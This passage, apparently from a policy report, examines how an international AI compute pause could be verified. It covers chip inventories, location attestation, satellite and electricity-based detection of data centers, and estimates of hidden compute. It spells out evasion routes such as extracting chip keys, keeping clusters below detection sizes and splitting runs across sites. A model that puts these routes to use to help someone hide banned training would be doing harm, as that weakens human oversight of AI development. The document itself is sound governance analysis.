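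[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the most the state can get from the deal for complying, and G is what it would gain by arming successfully. The expression in square brackets is the probability that cheating is revealed, either because it succeeds or because it is detected.

With S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, the monitor needs to catch at least 11% of failed attempts if a cheat has a 10% chance of success per period, and at least 71% if the chance is 30%. The faster a party can cheat, the more access its rival needs, and at some point that access becomes too dangerous to grant, so no deal is possible.

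The weapons model may be too optimistic when applied to AI. It assumes that everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists, because its owner wants the bargaining power. A company could secretly train an AI system and keep it for its own research, so training it successfully would not expose the cheating.

The historical record fits the argument reasonably well, although Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Coe and Vaynman mention one alternative, banning all motor vehicles and aircraft, including civilian ones. That would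 have been easier to verify but far more expensive. Switching off AI clusters entirely, instead of letting them run inference, would involve a similar tradeoff.

Daley applies the argument to a US-Chinese agreement under which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This is milder than a pause, since it allows the runs. Even so, he argues, each extra check exposes something valuable, such as how a company trains its models, and limiting the exposure leaves doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. Better AI tools for analyzing the evidence don't solve this, because they also make it easier to infer secrets from data shared for another purpose.

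He adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable. A country that expected a lasting advantage from winning the AI race would have little reason to accept monitoring.

### Inspections designed to reveal less

How much an inspection exposes depends partly on its design. In the first round of talks on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar.

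The second round produced a narrower plan, under which inspectors would watch one missile factory on each side. A sensor at the Soviet factory would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that inspectors would detect enough of them. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, for thirteen years.

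South Africa let only the IAEA team's leader and one colleague check its bomb records, to keep the designs from weapons experts. The two spent about four days in a vault comparing papers. For AI, Daley suggests chips that use cryptography to confirm how they have been used without revealing the details of the training.

A neutral inspectorate could also keep its findings confidential and report only whether a party is complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives governments a reason not to.

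### What sixty years of treaties provide for

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of how past treaties organize inspections. They used an Uppsala University database covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the inspectors into three groups: states inspecting each other, a new organization that the treaty creates, and an existing organization that takes on the job. They then compared how often different provisions appear with each group.

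Two-party treaties rely on the states for verification 95% of the time, while treaties with many parties use an organization 47% of the time. These organizations use remote monitoring, such as cameras, electronic seals and networks of seismometers, 8 to 9 times as often as states inspecting each other do. All ten clauses that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance are in two-party treaties.

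Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should use continuous remote monitoring first and send inspectors when something looks wrong. The figures only modestly support this. They come from a two-day research event and show what negotiators wrote into treaties, which may differ from what caught violations. Institutions may also use more remote monitoring simply because they keep track of nuclear material and detect explosions, which suit cameras and sensors.

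Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a more useful point about challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places the inspected party did not offer. States tend not to demand these inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. The paper therefore proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

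Nuclear and chemical inspectors often look for things with few innocent uses, or none in the case of sarin. AI chips have many, including the inference that a pause would allow. The difference is one of degree, since almost all technology is dual-use to some extent, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. But AI chips are among the harder technologies to inspect, and in this respect they resemble the aircraft factories of the 1920s more than the warships of that decade.

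Chips are also made in very large numbers, and the few hundred needed for a 10^24 FLOP run could be in almost any commercial building with enough power and cooling. By contrast, South Africa made all its highly enriched uranium in one plant, and the IAEA monitors about 1,300 facilities worldwide. Once verifiers know where the chips are, they can adapt nuclear inspection procedures to data centers, but the nuclear cases offer less help in finding the chips.

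Inspectors would also be harder to keep, and the rules harder to keep up to date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The procedures for chemical weapons have been largely stable since 1997, but the same researchers expect those for AI to need continuous revision because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

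Perhaps the most important difference is that software leaves no physical trace. South Africa's enrichment plant left hundreds of tonnes of waste, and its bomb makers left numbered parts that inspectors could match against logbooks. A chip that has trained a banned model looks the same afterward as one that has not, and the operator can delete the model and the logs. Old electricity bills might show that a cluster had been busy, but not what it had computed. Inspectors in 1993 could work out what a plant had made in 1978, but to do the same for a data center, they would need records made while the chips were running and stored where the operator could not change them.

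## Chip inventories

A banned training run may leave no trace in software, but the chips that performed it are physical objects, and only a few factories can make them. A verifier can try to account for all of them, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium:

unaccounted remainder = chips made − chips located − chips destroyed or worn out

The unaccounted remainder is the set of chips that the verifier knows were made but cannot trace to an owner or a place. If it is too small to complete a banned run, any such run must also use chips whose locations inspectors know.

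Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium, because they can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers. But the count has to be very accurate. By about the end of 2025, companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s. A 10^27 FLOP training run would take 320,000 of them 90 days, or 1.6% of the total. A verifier who could account for 99% of the world's chips could rule out a run of that size on the missing chips in 90 days, but not in five months. A 10^24 FLOP run over 90 days needs only 320 chips, or one in 63,000.

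### From the factory to the register

Factories called fabs print AI processors on silicon wafers. Packaging plants then join each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly, and other plants test the finished chips and build them into servers. Very few companies can do the hardest steps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging, while only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring at each of these stages and halt production at any plant that could not be monitored.

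Inspectors can check records from different stages of production against each other. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers deliver eight million stacks to a packaging plant. The plant should produce about a million chips. A failed packaging step can ruin both the processor and the memory, so if the plant reports only 950,000 chips, inspectors need to see the other 50,000 in the scrap. If the plant had secretly kept 50,000 working chips as fast as H100s, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months. Plants would therefore have to measure their scrap more carefully than South Africa measured its uranium waste.

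The verifier also has to account for the delay between production and sale when comparing records. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, assumes that a fab completes a processor about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that at the end of 2025 Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. An inventory based on sales would miss all of them, so the verifier should start from production.

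The Scher draft gives each country 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so that a country could not simply claim that a missing chip had broken. Salvaging parts from a broken chip would require permission.

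The register of chips already in use would rely on owners' declarations and sellers' records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Many of these records are outside the country being checked, so its government cannot easily alter them. They expect that even secret government projects will have bought their chips through channels that are traceable at some point.

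Inspectors then have to compare the register with the chips in the building. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, since it requires only access, people to count the chips, and cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors can check a random sample rather than every chip. If 320 of the 100,000 chips on a site's register were missing, about 940 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would probably also need to run a short speed test on the sampled chips, since someone could put a copied label on a broken chip.

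### Location checks built into chips

A chip could also prove roughly where it is without a visit. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the key is within 600 km of the server. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away, but never closer. Several servers can narrow down the area, perhaps enough to show that a chip has not left the country, but they cannot identify the building.

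The method proves where the key is, which might not be where the chip is. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. If a cheater extracts the key from the chip, another device can use it to answer from the declared site while the chip is used to train a model elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing chips lacked the necessary firmware (built-in software that controls the hardware), and that owners could decline to install it. They also doubted that those chips could resist tampering by a state. They cited an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that a version good enough to use against capable states would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready in months. They thought adding it to existing chips might take a year or two if the verifier was already tracking them. Even a perfect location check would not help find chips that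 are already missing, because whoever is hiding them would not install it.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

Factory monitoring, registers, physical counts and cameras work with today's hardware, but remote location checks are not yet reliable against a determined government. Scher and colleagues therefore propose gathering the chips in places where inspectors can watch them. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

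Under the plan, monitoring would begin on the first day at clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those above 1,000, and by day 100 at those above 100. Most chips would come under monitoring quickly because a few large sites hold most of the world's chips. The treaty text requires countries to consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days, but an appendix projects two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Four clusters of 80 chips would be enough for a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days, if their owners could get the clusters to work together.

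Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside the system. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, even using fast, low-precision arithmetic. But 22 clusters of 15 chips would together have enough computing power to do it in 90 days. The draft forbids connecting small clusters and relies largely on sales records and whistleblowers to detect violations.

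Governments could make consolidation more attractive by buying chips or offering cheap electricity at the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues suggest buying broken chips too, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. An amnesty would probably also help, since people who obtained chips illegally have a good reason not to register them.

### What the public numbers show

Outsiders currently have to estimate most of the inventory from financial information. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. It estimates the number of chips Nvidia has sold by dividing revenue by estimated prices. In most of the database's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

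A companion database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, assigns the chips to buyers. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and, where possible, checks the result against their capital spending. Koopmanschap and Barten summarize the totals as follows.

| | H100-equivalents | What the figure leaves unknown |
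|---|---|---|
| All chips counted | 20.2 million | Unsold chips and most older ones |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | Where most of them are, and who rents them |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | Which companies own them |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | How many belong to known companies |

Koopmanschap and Barten infer from the last row that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A million is a convenient figure within that range, but it is a guess. Many of the "other" chips belong to ordinary organizations that Epoch AI has not listed separately. Epoch AI says these include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own AI models, and scientific laboratories.

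The errors in these estimates are as large as the remainder that a verifier would want to measure. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its "other" category, which had been about a million H100-equivalents too high because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had deployed between 2 and 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. About 1.5 of these equal one H100, so that range alone leaves an uncertainty of some 670,000 H100-equivalents.

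Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the data centers housing about 15% of the chips, or 3 million, though it had looked only for large sites. If "located" means traced to a building, about 17 million chips had not been publicly located.

A chip's owner does not necessarily decide how it is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all rented from cloud companies.

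A government could compile a much better chip inventory than Epoch AI because it could order owners to report where their chips are. Those reports would probably cover most of the 17 million chips. Finding chips whose owners wanted to hide them would be harder.

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how uncertain that part could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, compared with about twice for most of the sales estimates.

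Epoch AI reached this range by combining two methods. The first scales up reported cases to allow for undetected ones, but the share detected could be from 10% to 80%. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, and both numbers are uncertain. The methods' median estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close. Most of these chips were probably already counted in the 20.2 million, since somebody outside China had to buy them first. They may therefore be part of the remainder but should not be added to it.

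Customs records provide another check. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an October 2026 analysis of these records found that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. The ownership figures give China about 6%, or 9% if the median estimate for smuggling is added. The two results agree fairly well, though they cover somewhat different periods. But one percentage point of 20 million chips is 200,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks.

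### What a million missing chips could train

If somebody gathered a million missing H100s and ran them at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, they would perform:

10^6 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

That is three times the highest compute threshold in the main proposals and about six times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run.

Nobody is likely to have all these chips in one place, because a site that large would be difficult to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts. For comparison, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of $35 billion.

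The missing chips probably also belong to many owners, who bought different types and are using them for paid work. A cheat would have to acquire the chips without attracting attention, then get mismatched chips to train one model efficiently. Splitting the run between sites would avoid needing one very large building, but the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make this easier.

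Other chips may be missing from the accounts because they are on their way to a data center. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If installation took two months, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips alone would be awaiting use at any time.

These obstacles matter much less at a low threshold. The 320 chips needed for a 10^24 FLOP run are 0.03% of a million. They would need less than half a megawatt and might already be in the same room. A remainder of a million chips might be tolerable under a ban at 10^27 FLOP if the verifier could show that nobody had gathered a third of them. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the same remainder would be enough for about 3,000 prohibited runs at once.

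### Chips already sold and chips yet to be made

A verifier has a much better chance of tracking new chips than of finding old ones. Inspectors can record a new chip's serial number before it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared site. If it disappears on the way, they know which chip is missing and roughly when it vanished. An older chip may have passed through several dealers, and the verifier may not know which country it is in.

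Tracking new production is imperfect. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a lower threshold makes it easier to divert enough chips in transit to exceed it. The chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would be only 0.016% of what Broadcom shipped to Google in one quarter. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production at a small number of plants, but they have no comparable way to deal with chips already sold.

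Starting a chip register early would help a great deal, because the stock of chips is growing so quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady rate of growth, the total stock grows just as fast, so it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Chips less than a year old would then provide 60% of all computing power, and those less than two years old 84%. A register begun two years before a pause could therefore cover 84% of the computing power that existed at the start of the pause. Chipmakers could begin one without any government having agreed to a pause.

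But chips sold before the register began would still exist. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A million hidden chips can train the same model whether they are 5% of the world's stock or 1%.

Hidden chips eventually wear out, but nobody knows how quickly. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because they make little difference while sales are growing fast. Retirements would matter more in a long pause, especially if governments also limited production. A verifier should be reluctant to remove chips from its count based on age alone, since owners could keep some running longer than expected by replacing failed parts.

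### Chinese, older and consumer chips

Outsiders know least about the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, made between 200,000 and about 800,000 in 2025, according to estimates that You and colleagues collected. They favor a figure near the top of that range, worth about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The lowest estimate, from the US Commerce Department, may count only chips produced entirely within China, leaving out those that Huawei made with TSMC processors or imported memory. The difference between the favored figure and the lowest is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in under 90 days.

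Estimates of China's installed computing power have similar problems. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about the country's infrastructure is hard to get. As Huawei replaces foreign parts with Chinese ones, fewer records outside China will show how much it produces. An inventory that satisfied the United States would therefore need inspectors in Chinese fabs and packaging plants, and China would presumably demand the same access to American ones.

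Older chips are a smaller gap, but they matter when the compute threshold is low. Epoch AI's sales figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Chips sold earlier add little to the world's total computing power. However, Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, has almost a third of the computing power of an H100, so about 1,000 A100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 90 days. The first owners of these older chips may have sold them years ago without recording the buyer.

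These inventories exclude consumer chips, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether anyone could use such chips to break an agreement. The chips are slower than data center chips and harder to connect, but people own far too many for inspectors to register. Better training methods could make them more useful for cheating. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 320 H100s to train in 90 days would take about four H100s in the same time. They conclude that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could monitor them.

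## The search for undeclared data centers

Chip inventories leave some chips unaccounted for, but a verifier can also look for the buildings that house them. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs a lot of power and cooling equipment, much of it outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The owner may also have applied for a building permit or a grid connection, and the power company will know how much electricity the site uses.

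Satellites are especially useful between rivals, because one government can photograph another's territory from orbit without its permission. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a writer who disclaims expertise, argues that if governments agreed to a pause now, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking running chips are not ready.

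### Reading a satellite image

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts look for data centers in ordinary daylight images. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. There is often a substation nearby, which looks like an open concrete lot full of transformers and thin steel frames. Backup generators look like rows of boxes the size of shipping containers. Cooling towers have a few large fans on top, each several feet across, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. A building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

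Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million, and clouds would hide part of the ground. A government with its own satellites could avoid buying images, but its analysts would still have to examine them.

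The study tried the method on two known sites. One was Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Local officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Such images can reveal violations of rules about large outdoor equipment. But because training happens inside the chips, images can only show that a site has the equipment to train a model, not whether it is breaking a training ban.

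The other site was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, said on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from April 3 showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Satellites had also recorded fenced construction yards there in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project.

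The best time to watch a data center is during construction. A data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so satellites can photograph it many times, and an image taken before the roof goes on may reveal how many rows of servers the hall will hold. Once the site is running, little changes outside except the cars in the parking lot. A verifier could use archived images to check how a suspicious building was constructed, even if nobody was watching it at the time.

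However, the analyst already knew where both sites were. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone could reliably find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Some of Amazon's designs may show no clear cooling equipment. The study also describes automated searches as mostly conceptual so far, since they would need many training images and have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

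Thermal cameras might help find undeclared data centers because they record the infrared light that warm surfaces give off. A 10 MW data center covering 2,000 square meters releases about 5 kilowatts per square meter, roughly five times the intensity of full sunlight. But most of that heat leaves as warm air or water vapor, which is harder to see than a hot roof. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful detail at that resolution, but it leaves testing to future research and gives no detection rate.

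### Epoch AI's map

Epoch AI runs the largest public effort to locate AI data centers. Its researchers first look for candidates in news stories, rumors, permits and existing databases, then examine satellite images of each one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how they estimate a site's size. They identify the type of cooling and count the cooling units and fans. They then use a model to estimate cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the equipment's floor space. They use the cooling capacity to estimate the site's power, and the power to estimate its computing capacity and cost.

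The cooling model has a large error. Epoch AI says the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, mostly because a photograph does not show how fast the fans turn. It estimated the capacity of Colossus at about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. At 1.4 kW per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that is 140,000 to 360,000 chips. Satellite images can thus show that a giant site exists, but they cannot replace a count of its chips.

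Epoch AI often narrows its estimates with information that a secret project would not publish. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio consists of weatherproof tents, rented halls and Meta's own buildings, so Epoch's researchers combined images of its cooling equipment with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. They based their count of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips at xAI's second Memphis site partly on Elon Musk's tweets.

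Epoch AI said its map covered 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. 404 Media quotes that statement, and Koopmanschap and Barten read the data the same way. Press accounts sometimes instead give 15% as the share still missing from the map.

The other 85% was unmapped but not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI was not trying to find every data center, and most owners were not trying to hide theirs, so the 15% does not measure how often a search would succeed. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A 100 MW site could house about 70,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks.

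### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one published test of detection by size. It used a classifier, released by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The classifier recognized every data center in the sample with a power capacity above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

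Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the sample, and a perfect score means little without it. If there were 10, a classifier that catches only 74% of such sites would still have had a 5% chance of catching them all. With 30 sites, a classifier that catches 90% would have had about the same chance, as would one that catches 97% with 100 sites. Four misses are also too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the classifier starts to fail.

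They also do not report how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers. In a country with a million buildings to check, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads. The classifier's results may look so much better than the Federation of American Scientists' assessment because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one somewhere in China.

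Koopmanschap and Barten cite cooling equipment in support of the 10 MW limit. They compare sites of four sizes, rounding power use to 1 kW per H100. The last column below assumes, as before, that the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
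| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant, usually with a substation | Not estimated | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to miss unless someone disguises it. It needs as much power as a small city, and the equipment to deliver that power and remove the heat takes up a lot of land.

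The clue to a data center with 10,000 chips is a row of tall cooling towers beside a small building. The data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, but cooling towers normally serve big buildings because they make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

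The mismatch disappears at 1,000, because a site of that size can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices. These are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so a chiller plant attracts no attention.

A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter shipping container. Its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings, so even a picture from a low-flying aircraft would show nothing distinctive. In an image from SatVu's thermal satellite, the container would cover two or three pixels.

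These detection limits are too high for most of the proposed bans. Satellites would probably miss a site with the few hundred H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP, or the few thousand needed for 10^25. They should find a site large enough to finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but one with just under 10,000 chips could complete that run in about ten months. A run would have to reach 10^27 FLOP before a violator using a single building would almost certainly need one large enough to stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that better chips will fit the same computing power into smaller sites.

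The 10,000 figure is less certain than it appears in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis using open sources, which shows that sites of this size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

### Unusual electricity use

A verifier with access to power companies' records can look for customers whose demand is high and nearly constant, as a data center's tends to be. Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night. The verifier could list every customer whose lowest hourly use in a day is close to the highest, remove those with an obvious explanation, and inspect the rest.

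How well this works depends on how many other customers have flat demand. At 10 MW, these include aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospitals and universities. The US Energy Information Administration has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. These mines also run computers day and night, so power use alone would not distinguish them from AI data centers.

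Still, a list of sites above 10 MW would be short enough to work through. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim's estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 such data centers worldwide (70% confidence interval). Pilz and Heim think this is probably too low because their data omit some companies' private data centers and some Chinese sites. Ten teams, each inspecting five sites a week, could visit 1,325 sites in about six months.

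The same approach is impractical at 0.1 MW. Supermarkets with large refrigerators, telephone exchanges and other businesses that run around the clock use about as much electricity as 100 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the United States has millions of mid-sized commercial customers. One team would need 4,000 years to visit a million of them. At about 1 MW, the list would include hotels, hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, so a verifier would need a reason other than electricity use to suspect a particular site.

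Searching electricity records for undeclared data centers also requires power companies to cooperate. A government can order domestic power companies to hand over their records, so the method is useful for finding a company that is hiding a cluster from its own regulators. It is much less useful against a rival state, which could alter the records before sharing them.

A site can also generate its own power and so stay out of the grid's records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this may come to seem normal as governments encourage data centers to supply their own electricity. But on-site generation can make a site easier to spot in overhead images, which showed the turbines at Colossus. Images can therefore reveal some sites that are missing from electricity records, and vice versa, though a data center inside a power plant could escape detection by either method.

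### When the owner is hiding

All these limits assume that nobody has tried to disguise the site. Concealment raises the minimum size that a verifier can expect to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They describe this range as very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment.

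Other sensors have narrower uses. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but a government can close its airspace to them. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from computers and cooling equipment, even if the equipment is underground. They have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data over an internal network.

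The need to avoid detection still makes cheating harder. Suppose someone has 320,000 hidden H100s, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days. Keeping every site below 10,000 chips would require at least 33 buildings, all with power, cooling, staff and fast connections to the others. Each of these requirements gives employees, suppliers and intelligence agencies another chance to notice. A 10^24 FLOP run would need only one small building and avoid nearly all of these difficulties.

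### How much computing could stay hidden

A few researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a determined government could hide from inspectors. The most detailed estimate is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly under mutual inspection, an agreement called Plan A. *AI 2040* estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year beforehand and that the United States carries out the plan competently.

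Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives a similar figure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he estimates that inspectors could trace all but 1.5% of existing chips. He argues that the giant data centers holding most chips are hard to hide, and that chipmakers' customer records would lead inspectors to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that their owners could declare. The low estimates therefore depend more on sales records and the concentration of chips in large data centers than on inspectors' ability to find small ones.

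A small percentage of the world's chips can still be a large number. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. With 200,000, a 10^27 FLOP run could be completed in under five months, and with 2.8 million, in about ten days. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide for the end of 2025. At that total, 0.1% would be about 20,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in under five months. Even the lowest figure in the range would therefore leave enough chips to violate most proposed bans.

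Plan A can tolerate a small hidden project because declared projects would keep improving for years, with vastly more chips than any hidden one, rather than pausing permanently. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the rapid phase of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Alexander reports that, according to the calculations behind the plan, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a training pause, the declared projects would stand still, so a hidden project of the same size could overtake them much sooner.

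The range is also very uncertain. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, writes that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. He lists covert projects among the subjects where more research would help most, including research on what governments or companies could do now to make them less viable.

Chip smuggling suggests the range may be too low. According to Epoch AI, indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That is about 1.5% of the world total at the time, slightly above the top of the *AI 2040* range. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling is 3.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the smugglers had several years and faced weaker controls than Plan A would impose. Many of their chips are also probably in ordinary Chinese data centers,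 which Beijing could declare.

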